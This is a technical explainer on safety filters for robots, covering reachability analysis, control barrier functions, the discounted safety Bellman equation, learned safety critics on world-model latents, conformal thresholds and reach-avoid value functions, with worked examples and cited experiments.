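# Learned safety critics and latent-space safety filters

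## What a safety filter is and what its classical guarantee assumes

A safety filter is a component that sits between a robot's controller and its motors. It checks each action the controller proposes, lets the action through if the robot can still avoid failure afterwards, and otherwise changes or replaces it. This controller, called the nominal policy, may be a planner, a neural network or a person with a joystick. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a survey unifying several approaches to safe control, divides every safety filter into three parts: a monitor that assesses the proposed action, an intervention scheme that alters it, and a fallback policy that takes over to keep the system away from failure. Because the filter does not depend on the task, engineers can retrain or swap the nominal policy without changing the filter.

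Engineers have traditionally built safety filters from equations of motion and a formula that defines failure. Newer filters learn both from recorded data, usually camera images. They take their definitions from the older theory and have to be measured against its guarantee.

### An open bag of sweets

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a learned filter for a robot arm that must handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The filter receives images from a wrist camera and a fixed camera, as well as the arm's pose. If a human operator grips the bag by its closed end and pulls up sharply, the sweets fall out, but the same lift from the open end is harmless.

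Once sweets lie on the table, the failure has happened and is visible in the image. States like this make up the failure set. A moment earlier, the table is still clean, but the bag has jerked upwards, the sweets are sliding towards the opening, and neither slowing down nor turning the bag will keep them in. Such states and the failure set together form the unsafe set, which contains every state from which failure can no longer be avoided. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has hit nothing yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to miss it. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this gap between present and inevitable violations as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Because of this gap, a filter that reacts only to visible failure reacts too late.

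A simulated task from Nakamura and colleagues illustrates how wide the gap can be. An arm reaches for a green block wedged between two red ones, which it may push and tilt but not topple. In one 28-step sequence, the learned failure detector flags only the final frame, where the red blocks have fallen over, whereas the learned safety value turns negative at step 14, when the blocks have just begun to tip.

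Two functions make the distinction computable. The margin function, ℓ, is negative on the failure set and positive elsewhere. For collisions, engineers usually choose the signed distance to the obstacle. The margin describes only the present. The safety value, V, is the lowest margin the system will ever reach from a state if it acts as safely as possible:

V(s) = max over policies π of [ min over times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) ]

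The inner minimum is the lowest value of ℓ along a trajectory, and the outer maximum selects the policy that makes this value as high as possible. If V(s) is negative, every policy eventually enters the failure set, so the unsafe set is the set of states where V < 0. A state with ℓ(s) > 0 and V(s) < 0 is not yet in the failure set, but no policy can avoid entering it. The ideal fallback policy chooses, at each step, the action that leads to the next state with the highest V.

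Replacing a yes-or-no question with a number in this way goes back to Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s. He showed that a pursuer and an evader can compete over their closest distance instead of over whether capture occurs, and that the best strategies for the distance game are also best for the capture game.

### Safe for all time

The classical guarantee depends on control-invariant sets. A set of states is control-invariant if, from every state in it, some available action keeps the system in the set. Suppose such a set contains no failure states and the system starts in it. The filter passes any proposed action that keeps the system in the set and replaces any other action with one that does, which exists by definition. By induction, the system never leaves the set and so never fails, whatever the nominal policy proposes.

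Large control-invariant sets are hard to find, but finding some control-invariant set is easy. For example, a robot that stands still away from obstacles has one, though Hsu and colleagues note that some customers may not want a robot that does nothing.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after the partial differential equation that V satisfies in continuous time, finds the largest safe set. The states with V ≥ 0 are exactly those from which safety is possible, so a filter that intervenes only at their boundary restricts the nominal policy as little as any safe filter can. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which the controller acts against a disturbance, such as wind or another aircraft, that can take any value within a fixed bound and respond instantly to the controller's choice. A state counts as safe only if the controller can keep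 the system safe against every such disturbance.

Control barrier functions reach a similar guarantee by a different route. A barrier function h is a smooth function that is non-negative on the set to be protected. At every state, some action must satisfy

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the set, h may fall quickly. At the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all, so the system cannot cross. The filter then picks the action closest to the nominal one that satisfies the inequality, which gives smoother corrections than an abrupt switch to the fallback. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, point out a practical bonus: if noise or modelling error does push the system out of the set, controllers that obey the inequality drive it back.

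Finding h is the hard part. No general method exists, and a careless construction can include unsafe states in the set it labels safe. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show this in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* with a simulated car on a race track. A standard construction that ignores the limits on acceleration produces a "safe" set containing many states from which the car cannot avoid leaving the track.

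### The five premises

Hsu and colleagues argue that a guarantee of this kind is conditional, meaning that a specified class of failure will not occur if stated conditions hold. They are answering an objection people sometimes raise, that such guarantees promise absolute safety, which no machine can deliver. The reachability filter's guarantee depends on five conditions.

- The dynamics are exact. The monitor evaluates V at the predicted next state, so the induction holds only if the prediction is right, up to whatever error the disturbance term covers.
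- The failure set is exact. The theorem protects against the states where ℓ is negative, and a spill that the formula omits does not count as a failure.
- The state is known. The filter has to look up V at the true state. Hsu and colleagues call perfect observation "always a simplification", and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) asks at least for fresh state estimates with justified bounds on their uncertainty.
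- The value is solved exactly. An error in V matters most near zero, where it can change the sign and turn a doomed state into an apparently safe one.
- The disturbance stays within its bound. A gust stronger than the designer allowed for falls outside the theorem. The probabilistic alternative assumes a known distribution instead of a bound, and accepts a small chance of failure even when every assumption holds.

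Barrier functions need the same things, with a valid h in place of an exact V.

### The Dubins car

Researchers like to test learned filters on a problem where all five premises hold, because there they can compare the result with an exact answer. The usual choice is the Dubins car, a vehicle that moves at fixed speed and can only steer. Its state is a position (x, y) and a heading θ, and one time step changes it as follows:

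x′ = x + Δt·v·cos θ,  y′ = y + Δt·v·sin θ,  θ′ = θ + Δt·a

Nakamura and colleagues set the speed v to 1 metre per second and the time step Δt to 0.05 seconds. The steering action a can be −1.25, 0 or 1.25 radians per second. The car must stay out of a disc of radius 0.5 metres centred on the origin, which gives the margin ℓ = x² + y² − 0.25.

At its maximum turn rate, the car drives a circle of radius 0.8 metres (speed divided by turn rate). If it is 0.9 metres from the obstacle's centre and heading straight for the centre, the margin is positive, at 0.56. But even the hardest possible turn brings the car to about 0.4 metres from the centre, which is inside the disc, so the safety value is about −0.1. A car on that heading can no longer avoid the obstacle once it is within roughly a metre of the centre, half a second before contact.

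With only three state variables, a computer can solve for V on a grid of states. Nakamura and colleagues use that solution as ground truth. Their learned filter gets only an image of the scene and the car's heading, and they check whether its value has the same sign as the grid solution.

Grid-based methods work only for systems with few state variables. Wang and colleagues needed about 159 million grid points for a car model with five state variables, and they put the practical limit on standard hardware at around six.

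### Why the bag breaks every premise

The sweets example meets none of these conditions. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) lists the general problems with manipulation from camera images: the state is complex and only partly visible, a model or simulator may not exist, and the constraint is very hard to write down.

The cameras in the bag experiment show the wrapper but not the positions of the sweets inside, so the state is unknown. Even if those positions were known, someone would still have to model how a soft bag folds around a gripper while dozens of loose objects slide over one another. Coffee overflowing a cup has no short list of state variables either. A person can easily see these failures, but nobody has a formula that turns pixels into a distance from spilling. Solving for V exactly is also infeasible, because the compressed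 description of the two camera images has 98,304 numbers and a grid can handle only about six. The disturbance is meant to cover error in the equations of motion, and a designer who has no such equations has no principled way to bound it. A stiffer bag or heavier sweets would change the motion by an amount that nobody specified in advance.

### World models, critics and actors

A learned filter replaces each of these with a trained substitute. A world model replaces the state and the dynamics. Its encoder compresses the current observation, often together with a summary of earlier ones, into a vector z, the latent state. Its predictor takes z and an action and outputs the next latent state, or a distribution over it. Engineers train both on recorded sequences of observations and actions, for instance by penalising the difference between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the next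 observation. Once trained, the model can run forward on its own predictions without moving the robot, which researchers call imagination. A classifier on z, trained on images that people have labelled as safe or failed, replaces the formula for failure.

The value and the fallback policy come from reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error. The safety critic, Q(z, a), is a network that estimates how safe it is to take action a now and act as safely as possible afterwards. Its training target comes from a recursion called the safety Bellman equation. The actor, which serves as the fallback policy, is a second network that is trained to output the action the critic scores highest. The critic's score for the actor's action is an estimate of V.

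Hsu and colleagues write that filters that rely on neural critics have shown practical use but "come with no guarantees". In practice, designers leave some room for error by intervening whenever the estimated value falls to or below a small positive threshold, ε. In the bag experiment ε was 0.3, whereas the exact theory would allow zero.

### Setting a threshold by conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses data held out from training to choose such a threshold, without changing the critic. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the basic rule. The method starts with an acceptable error rate α and a score for each of n held-out examples. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold. The score of a new example will be at or below this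 threshold with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose an engineer applies this rule to a filter, using 99 states known to be unsafe, and wants the filter to miss at most 5% of such states. The score is the critic's value, and ε is the 95th smallest of the 99 values. A new unsafe state's value is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among the old ones, and in 95 of those cases it lies at or below ε and triggers the filter. With fewer than 19 unsafe examples, the required rank exceeds the number of examples, and the only threshold that meets the 5% target makes the filter intervene all the time.

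The argument works for a critic of any quality, but a bad critic's valid threshold is so high that the robot can hardly move. The 95% is an average over all unsafe states, so a filter can meet it and still miss most cases of one rare kind of grasp.

The argument does need exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the calibration examples and the new one stays the same when their order is shuffled. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker condition, as *Making learning more transparent using conformalized performance prediction* (2020) notes. Robot data can easily violate it. Consecutive frames of one lift are nearly identical, so 99 frames from a single spill provide far less information than 99 separate spills. A working filter also changes where the robot goes, so the states it encounters in use may differ from those in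 calibration runs recorded without the filter.

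## The safety Bellman equation and how a critic learns it

The safety value V depends on an entire future trajectory, but a learner only has data from single steps, each with a state, its margin, an action and the next state. The safety Bellman equation expresses V in terms of one such step, so V can be learned from that data.

### From a whole trajectory to one step

Take a system in which the current state s and the action a determine the next state s′. The lowest margin of a trajectory splits into the present and the rest:

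min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) = min{ ℓ(s₀), min over t ≥ 1 of ℓ(sₜ) }

The policy cannot change ℓ(s₀), because the system is already there. It can only raise the other term, and the best it can do is to move to the next state with the highest V. Therefore

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

When a sequence unavoidably ends in a negative margin, that margin passes back unchanged through every minimum. This is how the value for the tipping blocks in the previous section could turn negative 14 steps before the blocks lay flat.

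Ordinary reinforcement learning adds rewards up instead, and its equation is V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ], where r is the reward. In a sum, good moments can offset bad ones. Suppose a robot arm holds a bag with a margin of 1 for 100 steps and then spills it, at a margin of −1. The margins add up to 99. A more cautious motion that keeps the margin at 0.1 for all 101 steps adds up to only 10.1, so a learner that maximises the sum would choose the motion that spills. The minimum margin is −1 for the motion that spills and 0.1 for the cautious one, which ranks them correctly. A designer could enlarge the penalty for spilling, but the size needed would depend on how long the task lasts.

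### Why the equation needs a discount

Reinforcement learning solves such an equation by starting from a guess for V, computing the right-hand side at every state, and using the result as the next guess. This works from any starting point if the update is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most a fixed constant below 1. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) notes that the update for the usual discounted sum of rewards is a contraction, with the discount factor γ as the constant, but that the undiscounted safety update is not.

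For example, if ℓ never falls below −1 and the initial guess is V = −5 everywhere, the update returns −5 again, because the minimum of ℓ and −5 is −5. A guess of −6 also stays unchanged, so the two guesses remain exactly 1 apart after every update. The equation therefore has infinitely many solutions, of which the true value is the largest, and a learner that starts with too low a guess never reaches it.

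Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, repaired this by mixing in some of the present margin:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends immediately and only the current margin counts.

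The proof that this version is a contraction takes a few lines. Write B[V] for the right-hand side, and let D be the largest gap between two guesses V₁ and V₂ at any state. The terms (1 − γ)ℓ(s) cancel, which leaves

|B[V₁](s) − B[V₂](s)| = γ |min{ℓ(s), max V₁(s′)} − min{ℓ(s), max V₂(s′)}|

≤ γ |max V₁(s′) − max V₂(s′)|

≤ γ max over a of |V₁(s′) − V₂(s′)| ≤ γD

The first inequality holds because capping two numbers at the same level cannot increase the difference between them. The second holds because the maxima of two functions differ by no more than the largest difference between the functions at any one action. Each sweep therefore shrinks the gap to at most γ times its size, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem there is exactly one solution, and repeated sweeps converge to it from any starting guess. A bounded disturbance adds a minimum over its possible values, which cannot widen the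 gap either.

### What the discount hides

The unique solution is not quite the safety value. Suppose failure is unavoidable in k steps, with a margin of 1 at every step before it and −1 when it comes. The true value is −1 all the way back. The discounted value starts at −1 at the failure, and one step earlier it is (1 − γ) + γ·(−1) = 1 − 2γ. Repeating the step gives

V = 1 − 2γᵏ

which turns positive once γᵏ drops below one half. At γ = 0.9 this happens seven steps before the failure, where the value is 0.04. At γ = 0.99 it happens from 69 steps. With the Dubins car's time step of 0.05 seconds, those distances are about a third of a second and three and a half seconds.

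| γ | Sweeps needed to cut the initial error tenfold | Doomed states pass as safe from, at ε = 0 | The same at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 7 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.99 | 230 | 69 steps | 105 steps |
| 0.999 | 2,302 | 693 steps | 1,050 steps |

Discounting can only raise the value, because the margin ℓ(s) that it mixes in is never smaller than min{ℓ(s), max V(s′)}. The discounted value therefore lies between the true value and the margin. States in the failure set still have negative values, and truly safe states still have values of zero or above. The only states that can be misclassified are those that have not failed yet but can no longer avoid failure, which are the states a filter is meant to catch. In the example with γ = 0.9, a filter would let the nominal policy continue until six steps before the failure and then intervene, when no action can prevent it.

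How negative the margin becomes at failure also matters. If it reaches only −0.1 instead of −1, the doomed states in the example count as safe at γ = 0.99 when they are 10 or more steps before failure, rather than 69 or more. A signed distance is similarly only slightly negative in a grazing collision, where the overlap is small.

Engineers use two remedies together. They raise γ during training, for instance from 0.9 to 0.99, so that the critic quickly finds a rough solution and then refines it as the look-ahead grows. They also keep the threshold ε above zero. At γ = 0.99, the bag experiment's threshold of 0.3 would extend the warning in the example from 68 steps to 104. However, the filter then also overrides actions in safe states whose lowest future margin is between 0 and 0.3. Any threshold below 1 still misses the most distant failures, because the discounted value of a doomed state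 gets closer to 1 the further away the failure is. For tasks that also have a target to reach, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues derive a discounted equation whose errors are conservative.

### Learning from samples

A sweep over every state is impossible when the states are camera images or have dozens of dimensions. The learner works from sampled transitions instead, and it stores a value for each action, the safety critic:

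Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

For each transition it computes the right-hand side from its current estimates, calls the result the target y, and moves the old estimate part of the way there:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ y − Q(s, a) ]

where α is the learning rate. Take ℓ(s) = 0.6, a best next value of −0.4 and γ = 0.9. The target is 0.06 − 0.36 = −0.30, and with α = 0.1 an old estimate of 0.5 falls to 0.42. Only the formula for y differs from ordinary Q-learning, so existing algorithms carry over almost unchanged. Fisac and colleagues checked Q-learning with this target against analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. The form is still in use: Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*,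 apply it to cars swerving on slippery roads. Nothing in the update requires s to be a physical state, so it can also run on the latent states of a world model.

Each step away from the exact equation adds an error of its own, and the errors do not all point the same way.

Taking a maximum over noisy estimates makes the critic too optimistic. If ten available actions all have a true value of −0.1, and each estimate is independently off by +0.2 or −0.2 with equal odds, the highest estimate will be +0.1 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, so a state with no safe action looks safe. The usual defence is to use one network to choose the action and another to score it. In the deep version of the safety update, the second network is a target network, a lagging copy of the first. This helps only partly, because the copy shares many of the original's errors.

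With continuous actions such as joint torques, the learner cannot try every a′, so actor-critic methods replace the maximum with the critic's score for the action the actor chooses. If the actor misses the best action, the target is lower than the maximum would make it. This pessimism is fairly harmless and even useful, because the critic then estimates how safe the robot will be under its actual fallback policy, which is the only one the filter can use.

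When transitions are random, a positive value no longer rules out failure. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) puts an average over possible next states inside the equation's minimum. An action that leads to a value of 1 nine times out of ten and to −1 otherwise can then score up to 0.8, despite a one-in-ten chance of failure. The paper's convergence proof also assumes that sampled targets are correct on average. Targets computed from a single sampled next state can be too low on average, because the average of a minimum can be lower than the minimum of an average.

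The neural network causes the most serious problem, because the contraction proof covers only an update applied exactly at every state. Fitting a network to the updated values can push two value estimates apart again. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) states that convergence of the combined procedure is an open question for equations of this type. Rao and colleagues use an operator that caps the task value by the safety value, so that one policy learns both. They prove convergence for values stored in a table, but concede that neural networks break the strict guarantee. The effect was small on their benchmark of 11 simulated control tasks with adversarial disturbances, where the average violation cost never exceeded 0.03.

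*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related instability. The critic, the actor and any adversary that chooses the disturbance learn from one another simultaneously, without a fixed reference, so errors can build up over long horizons.

### Looking more than one step ahead

A one-step target is also slow. News of a failure moves back by a single step per round of updates, and until it arrives, the target for an earlier state rests on the critic's own guess. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, use a longer stretch of the recorded trajectory. In the sign convention used here, their target is

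y = min{ ℓₜ, ℓₜ₊₁, …, ℓₜ₊ₙ₋₁, b }

The number of steps n is random for each sample and averages 1/(1 − λ). With probability δⁿ, the last entry, b, is the critic's value at the state n steps ahead. Otherwise, b is a number too high to affect the minimum. With λ = 0, the target covers one step, and as λ approaches 1, it approaches the lowest margin of a whole recorded run. The target contains no maximum over actions because the method evaluates an existing policy rather than searching for a safer one.

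The parameter δ replaces γ in making the update a contraction, and the contraction constant is the average of δⁿ. At the paper's main setting, λ = δ = 0.99, that average is about 0.5, so each sweep roughly halves the error, whereas a discounted update with γ = 0.99 removes only 1% of it. The solution is still too optimistic, but less so. In the earlier example it is 1 − 2·0.99ᵏ(1 + 0.01k), which stays negative, counting back from the failure, until k = 167.

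Chen and colleagues tested the method on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They trained a walking policy, disturbed the robot so that some runs ended in failure, and learned the policy's safety value from recordings of the runs. In simulation, the robot had 37 joints and walked on flat ground, crossed slopes and stairs, or dodged balls thrown at it. For balance, the margin turned negative if the robot's base sank below 20 centimetres or leaned more than 45 degrees. The team then applied critics trained in simulation to recordings of a real 29-joint G1 as people pushed it or threw balls at it.

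The first number in each table cell is the warning time, as a share of the time from the start of a run to the failure. The second is the share of doomed states that the critic scored as safe. The one-step baseline is the discounted update with γ raised from 0.9 to 0.99. The supervised critic learned directly from the lowest margin later observed in each run, which requires complete, separated episodes.

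| Task | λ-Reachability, λ = 0.99 | One-step discounted | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 99.98% / 0.21% | 22.05% / 49.31% | 99.99% / 0.09% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 97.92% / 6.49% | 21.94% / 59.68% | 99.35% / 2.71% |
| Simulation, thrown balls | 99.40% / 6.12% | 22.61% / 60.47% | 99.72% / 2.05% |
| Real robot, pushes | 80.91% / 20.31% | 62.07% / 45.21% | 84.42% / 19.92% |
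| Real robot, thrown balls | 73.59% / 30.54% | 13.52% / 72.20% | 79.63% / 23.21% |

A critic that labeled every state unsafe would score perfectly on both measures. The squared error of the predicted values rules this out. On flat ground in simulation, the error was 0.09 for λ-Reachability and 1.04 for the baseline.

The baseline could probably do better than these results suggest. In simulation it trained for only 2,000 steps, with a target network that moved 5% of the way towards the current critic every tenth step. That is roughly equivalent to replacing the target network ten times, which left little chance for information about a fall to reach the values of much earlier states. For the real robot, training lasted 10,000 steps, but λ-Reachability also had extra loss terms that the baseline lacked, one of which trained the sign of the value directly. The λ = 0 variant, which is a fairer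 comparison, reached warning times of 74% for pushes and 41% for balls, so the longer look-ahead accounts for only part of the gap on the real robot.

More look-ahead was not always better. For pushes on the real robot, λ = 0.5 did best, with a warning time of 84%. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy body sensors make the distant future hard to predict, whereas the balls followed smooth paths tracked by motion capture. They advise matching the average look-ahead to the typical time between a disturbance and a failure.

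Two of their design choices also make the critic more optimistic. The critic initially scores every state as very safe, which prevents the self-reproducing pessimism described earlier. The target uses the more optimistic of two critics' estimates, to keep false alarms from spreading backwards. Both choices make training more stable, but for a filter a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. On the real robot, the critic still scored a fifth of the doomed states as safe in the pushing test and nearly a third in the ball test, and the experiments did not use it to control the robot.

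### Discounting the margin itself

El-Hajj and colleagues remove the sign error by putting the discount somewhere else. They build on a value function that multiplies each future margin by a factor that shrinks with time. They work mainly with the problem of reaching a target, which gives their "reach-cost" value its name, and the version for avoiding failure follows by the same argument. In discrete steps it is

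V(s) = max over policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of γᵗ ℓ(sₜ) ]

and the corresponding equation is

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), γ max over a of V(s′) }

The factor γ multiplying the next value makes this a contraction, by the same two inequalities as before. Since γᵗ is positive, it never changes the sign of a margin, so V is negative exactly when failure is unavoidable, for any γ between 0 and 1. This means γ doesn't have to approach 1 for the unsafe set to be correct.

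They tested the avoidance version on a Dubins car, training a small network for 200,000 steps with a listed discount factor of about 0.95. With that discount factor, the older equation would classify the doomed states in the worked example as safe if they were 14 or more steps from failure. The learned boundary of the unsafe set closely matched the one from an undiscounted grid solver, although the values on either side differed in size. The problem was easy to learn because it had only three state variables and the training targets were computed from known equations of motion.

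The sign of the value is exact, but its magnitude can be too small for a network to learn reliably. Over an infinite horizon, γᵗℓ shrinks towards zero along any safe trajectory, so every safe state has a value of exactly zero, however far it is from the edge. A doomed state k steps from failure has the value −γᵏ in the worked example. At γ = 0.9, that is −0.48 seven steps from failure but less than 0.05 below zero from 29 steps, so a network with errors of 0.05 could not separate such a state from a safe one. A positive threshold does not help, because it would flag every safe state as well. An exact solution to this equation classifies distant failures correctly, unlike an exact solution to the older one, but it gives the network very little signal to learn from.

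A fixed time limit makes the discount unnecessary. Feng and colleagues let the value depend on the time step k and set it equal to the margin at the final step K. Leaving out the disturbance, their equation is

V(s, k) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′, k + 1) }

The values at the final step are known, so working backwards from them gives a unique solution even if the Bellman update is not a contraction. The method trains the network on one block of time steps at a time, starting with the last, and freezes each block before moving to the preceding one. Before freezing a block, it compares the network's values with simulated runs and gives extra weight to states that the network scored as safe but that failed in the run. The method handled benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions and a racing car whose input has more than 16,000. The learned value covers only the K steps it was trained for,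 and training needs a simulator that can start from any sampled state and try chosen actions there.

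## Values for reaching a target without failing

A filter can keep a robot safe forever without letting it finish its task. For example, an arm may have to carry a bag past a glass while the nominal policy keeps proposing a move that comes too close. The filter replaces the move with a stop each time, so the arm never gets past the glass. The safety value stays positive throughout because the arm can keep avoiding failure by holding still. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues call the missing property liveness, meaning that the system eventually achieves its goal.

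A fallback policy whose only task is to avoid failure has a related weakness, because it has to succeed forever and no test runs that long. If the policy instead has to bring the robot to a known resting position within 20 steps, a 20-step test shows whether it does.

### Two margins instead of one

The reach-avoid value is positive when the system can reach a target without failing on the way. It needs a second margin, g, which is positive inside the target and negative outside it. The failure margin ℓ keeps its meaning. The value is

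V(s) = max over policies and times t ≥ 0 of min{ g(sₜ), ℓ(s₀), ℓ(s₁), …, ℓ(sₜ) }

For a given t, the minimum is positive only if the system is in the target at time t and has not failed at any point up to then. Events after t do not affect this minimum.

The states that can reach the target without failing first cannot be found by taking the states that can reach the target and keeping those that can also avoid failure. Hsu and colleagues give two reasons. A car may be able to reach an exit by driving through a barrier, or miss the barrier by turning away from the exit, but not reach the exit and miss the barrier. Its state is in both sets, yet it cannot reach the exit safely. A system may also be able to reach the target before failing even though it cannot avoid failing later, so the intersection leaves its state out. This second case is dangerous for a filter, because the reach-avoid value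 stays positive until the system reaches the target, even if a crash is then unavoidable.

### A target the robot can stay in

A system that reaches the target stays safe for all time if the target is a control-invariant set without failure states and the designer has a controller that keeps the system inside it. From any state with a positive value, the fallback reaches this terminal safe set without failing, and the known controller then takes over.

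The states with a positive value also form a control-invariant set. After one step along a safe route to the target, the rest of that route is still available, so the new state has a positive value too. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* that this set is typically larger than the target. A designer can therefore start with a small target set they are confident is safe and use a learned fallback to extend it.

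The robot need not stand still in such a set. The Dubins car, which cannot stop, can stay in one by circling forever clear of the obstacle. For the bag of sweets, an obvious choice is the bag lying flat on the table with the gripper at rest. That choice cannot be certified with an equation, but an engineer can check it by leaving the bag there and watching.

Requiring that the robot be able to reach the terminal set makes the filter somewhat more cautious, because a state from which the robot could stay safe indefinitely but not reach that set now counts as unsafe. The filter keeps the terminal set reachable but doesn't guarantee arrival, since a nominal policy can keep the robot elsewhere in the permitted region forever. If arrival matters, the designer has to set a deadline after which the fallback takes the robot to the terminal set.

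### The discounted recursion

Without a discount, the reach-avoid value satisfies

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) } }

The inner maximum takes the better of two options, which are to count the target margin now or to continue to the best next state. The outer minimum caps the result at the present failure margin, so a later arrival cannot make up for a failure. This update is not a contraction, and Hsu and colleagues repair it much as the avoid-only equation was repaired:

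V(s) = (1 − γ) min{ g(s), ℓ(s) } + γ min{ ℓ(s), max{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) } }

As in the avoid-only equation, the first term covers an episode that ends immediately. Such an episode succeeds only if the system is already in the target and has not failed. The second term is the undiscounted equation. The contraction argument from the previous section also applies here, and Q-learning on a finite table of states and actions converges to the unique solution.

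Take a state k safe steps from the target, with a target margin of −1 before arrival and 1 on arrival, and a failure margin of 1 throughout. At the target the value is 1. One step earlier it is −(1 − γ) + γ·1 = 2γ − 1, and repeating the step gives

V = 2γᵏ − 1

This is the avoid-only result with its sign reversed. At γ = 0.9, the value is 0.06 six steps from the target and −0.04 seven steps away, even though the system can still reach the target safely. At γ = 0.99, the value turns negative at 69 steps.

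The error changes direction because the two equations treat interrupted episodes differently. In the avoid-only equation, an episode that ends early counts as safe if nothing has gone wrong yet, which raises the value of states where failure is unavoidable. In the reach-avoid equation, it counts as unsuccessful unless the system has already reached the target, which lowers the value of states that need more time. The term min{g, ℓ} can never exceed the term it is mixed with, so discounting can only lower the value. A filter that uses the exact solution may therefore intervene too early, but it never classifies a state as good if the system cannot reach the target from there without failing.

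Hsu and colleagues prove that, for any γ below 1, every state with a non-negative discounted value belongs to the true reach-avoid set, and that increasing γ never removes any of these states. As γ approaches 1, the discounted set approaches the true one, provided that the true set has a non-empty interior and that the undiscounted value is nowhere locally constant along its zero level. The second condition rules out whole regions where the value is exactly zero, which even an arbitrarily small discount could exclude.

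### How the first critics did

The theorem applies to the exact solution, but experiments in the same 2021 paper show how far a trained network can fall short of it. The team trained deep Q-networks on several simulated systems and compared the sign of each critic's value with what happened when its own policy ran from the same state. In a false success, the critic predicts that the policy will reach the target without failing, but the policy does not.

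| System | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dubins car, high turning rate | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Dubins car, low turning rate | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander, 6 state variables | 20% | 4% |
| Attacker against defender, two Dubins cars | 23.3% | 6.7% |

In every row, the critic's errors are more often on the dangerous side, the opposite of what the theorem guarantees for the exact value. The network also did not learn the value well when training started with γ as high as 0.99.

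To fix this, they treated the network as an "untrusted oracle". Before accepting an action, the filter simulates the learned policy from the resulting state and checks whether it reaches the target. On the Dubins car, this reduced the false-success rate to zero by construction, because the simulator was accurate.

The check is limited by what the simulator includes. In the attacker-defender game, the simulated defender followed its own learned policy. The team then sampled starting states from which the attacker had won and tried 59,049 fixed action sequences for the defender. In 33% of these cases, at least one sequence kept the attacker from winning.

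The paper also compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on a simple task, in which a point drifts steadily upwards and must steer sideways to avoid obstacles and reach a target. Ordinary reinforcement learning received a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for hitting an obstacle. It did well only when the penalty was suitable, and even then its policies often passed close to the obstacles. When two thin obstacles blocked the centre, these policies failed to steer around them, whereas the reach-avoid policy succeeded from nearly every starting point where it should have.

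A newer comparison is much less favourable to the 2021 method. Feng and colleagues used it as a baseline in a simulated road narrowed by a stranded vehicle, where two oncoming cars must both get through and one has to give way early. The critic rated 99.97% of the tested starting states as safe, but its policy succeeded from only 3.5% of them. Feng and colleagues' own method succeeded from 99.7%. Safe solutions existed from all these states, so the critic's ratings were correct for the best possible policy but wrong for its own policy, which is the one a filter depends on.

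*Agile But Safe* (2024) conditions the reach-avoid value on one policy, the fast walking policy of a four-legged robot. The value predicts when this policy will fail, and a separate recovery policy then takes over. A low value therefore triggers the recovery policy but does not indicate whether that policy can still prevent a failure.

### Keeping the sign exact

Later work moved the discount so that it no longer changes the sign. *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced a value function that is positive exactly on the reach-avoid set and whose update is a contraction. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, use the equation

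V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max{ g(s), γ max over a of V(s′) } }

with an additional minimum over bounded disturbances. In the worked example the value is now γᵏ, which is positive at any distance, so γ does not have to rise towards 1 during training. If γ is small enough relative to how fast the dynamics pull neighbouring states apart, the value also has no jumps, which makes it easier for a network to fit.

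As with the avoid-only equation of El-Hajj and colleagues, distant outcomes have little effect on the value. But a small positive threshold is useful here because states from which the robot can only stall have a value of zero. The threshold rejects those states and rules out only the slowest successes.

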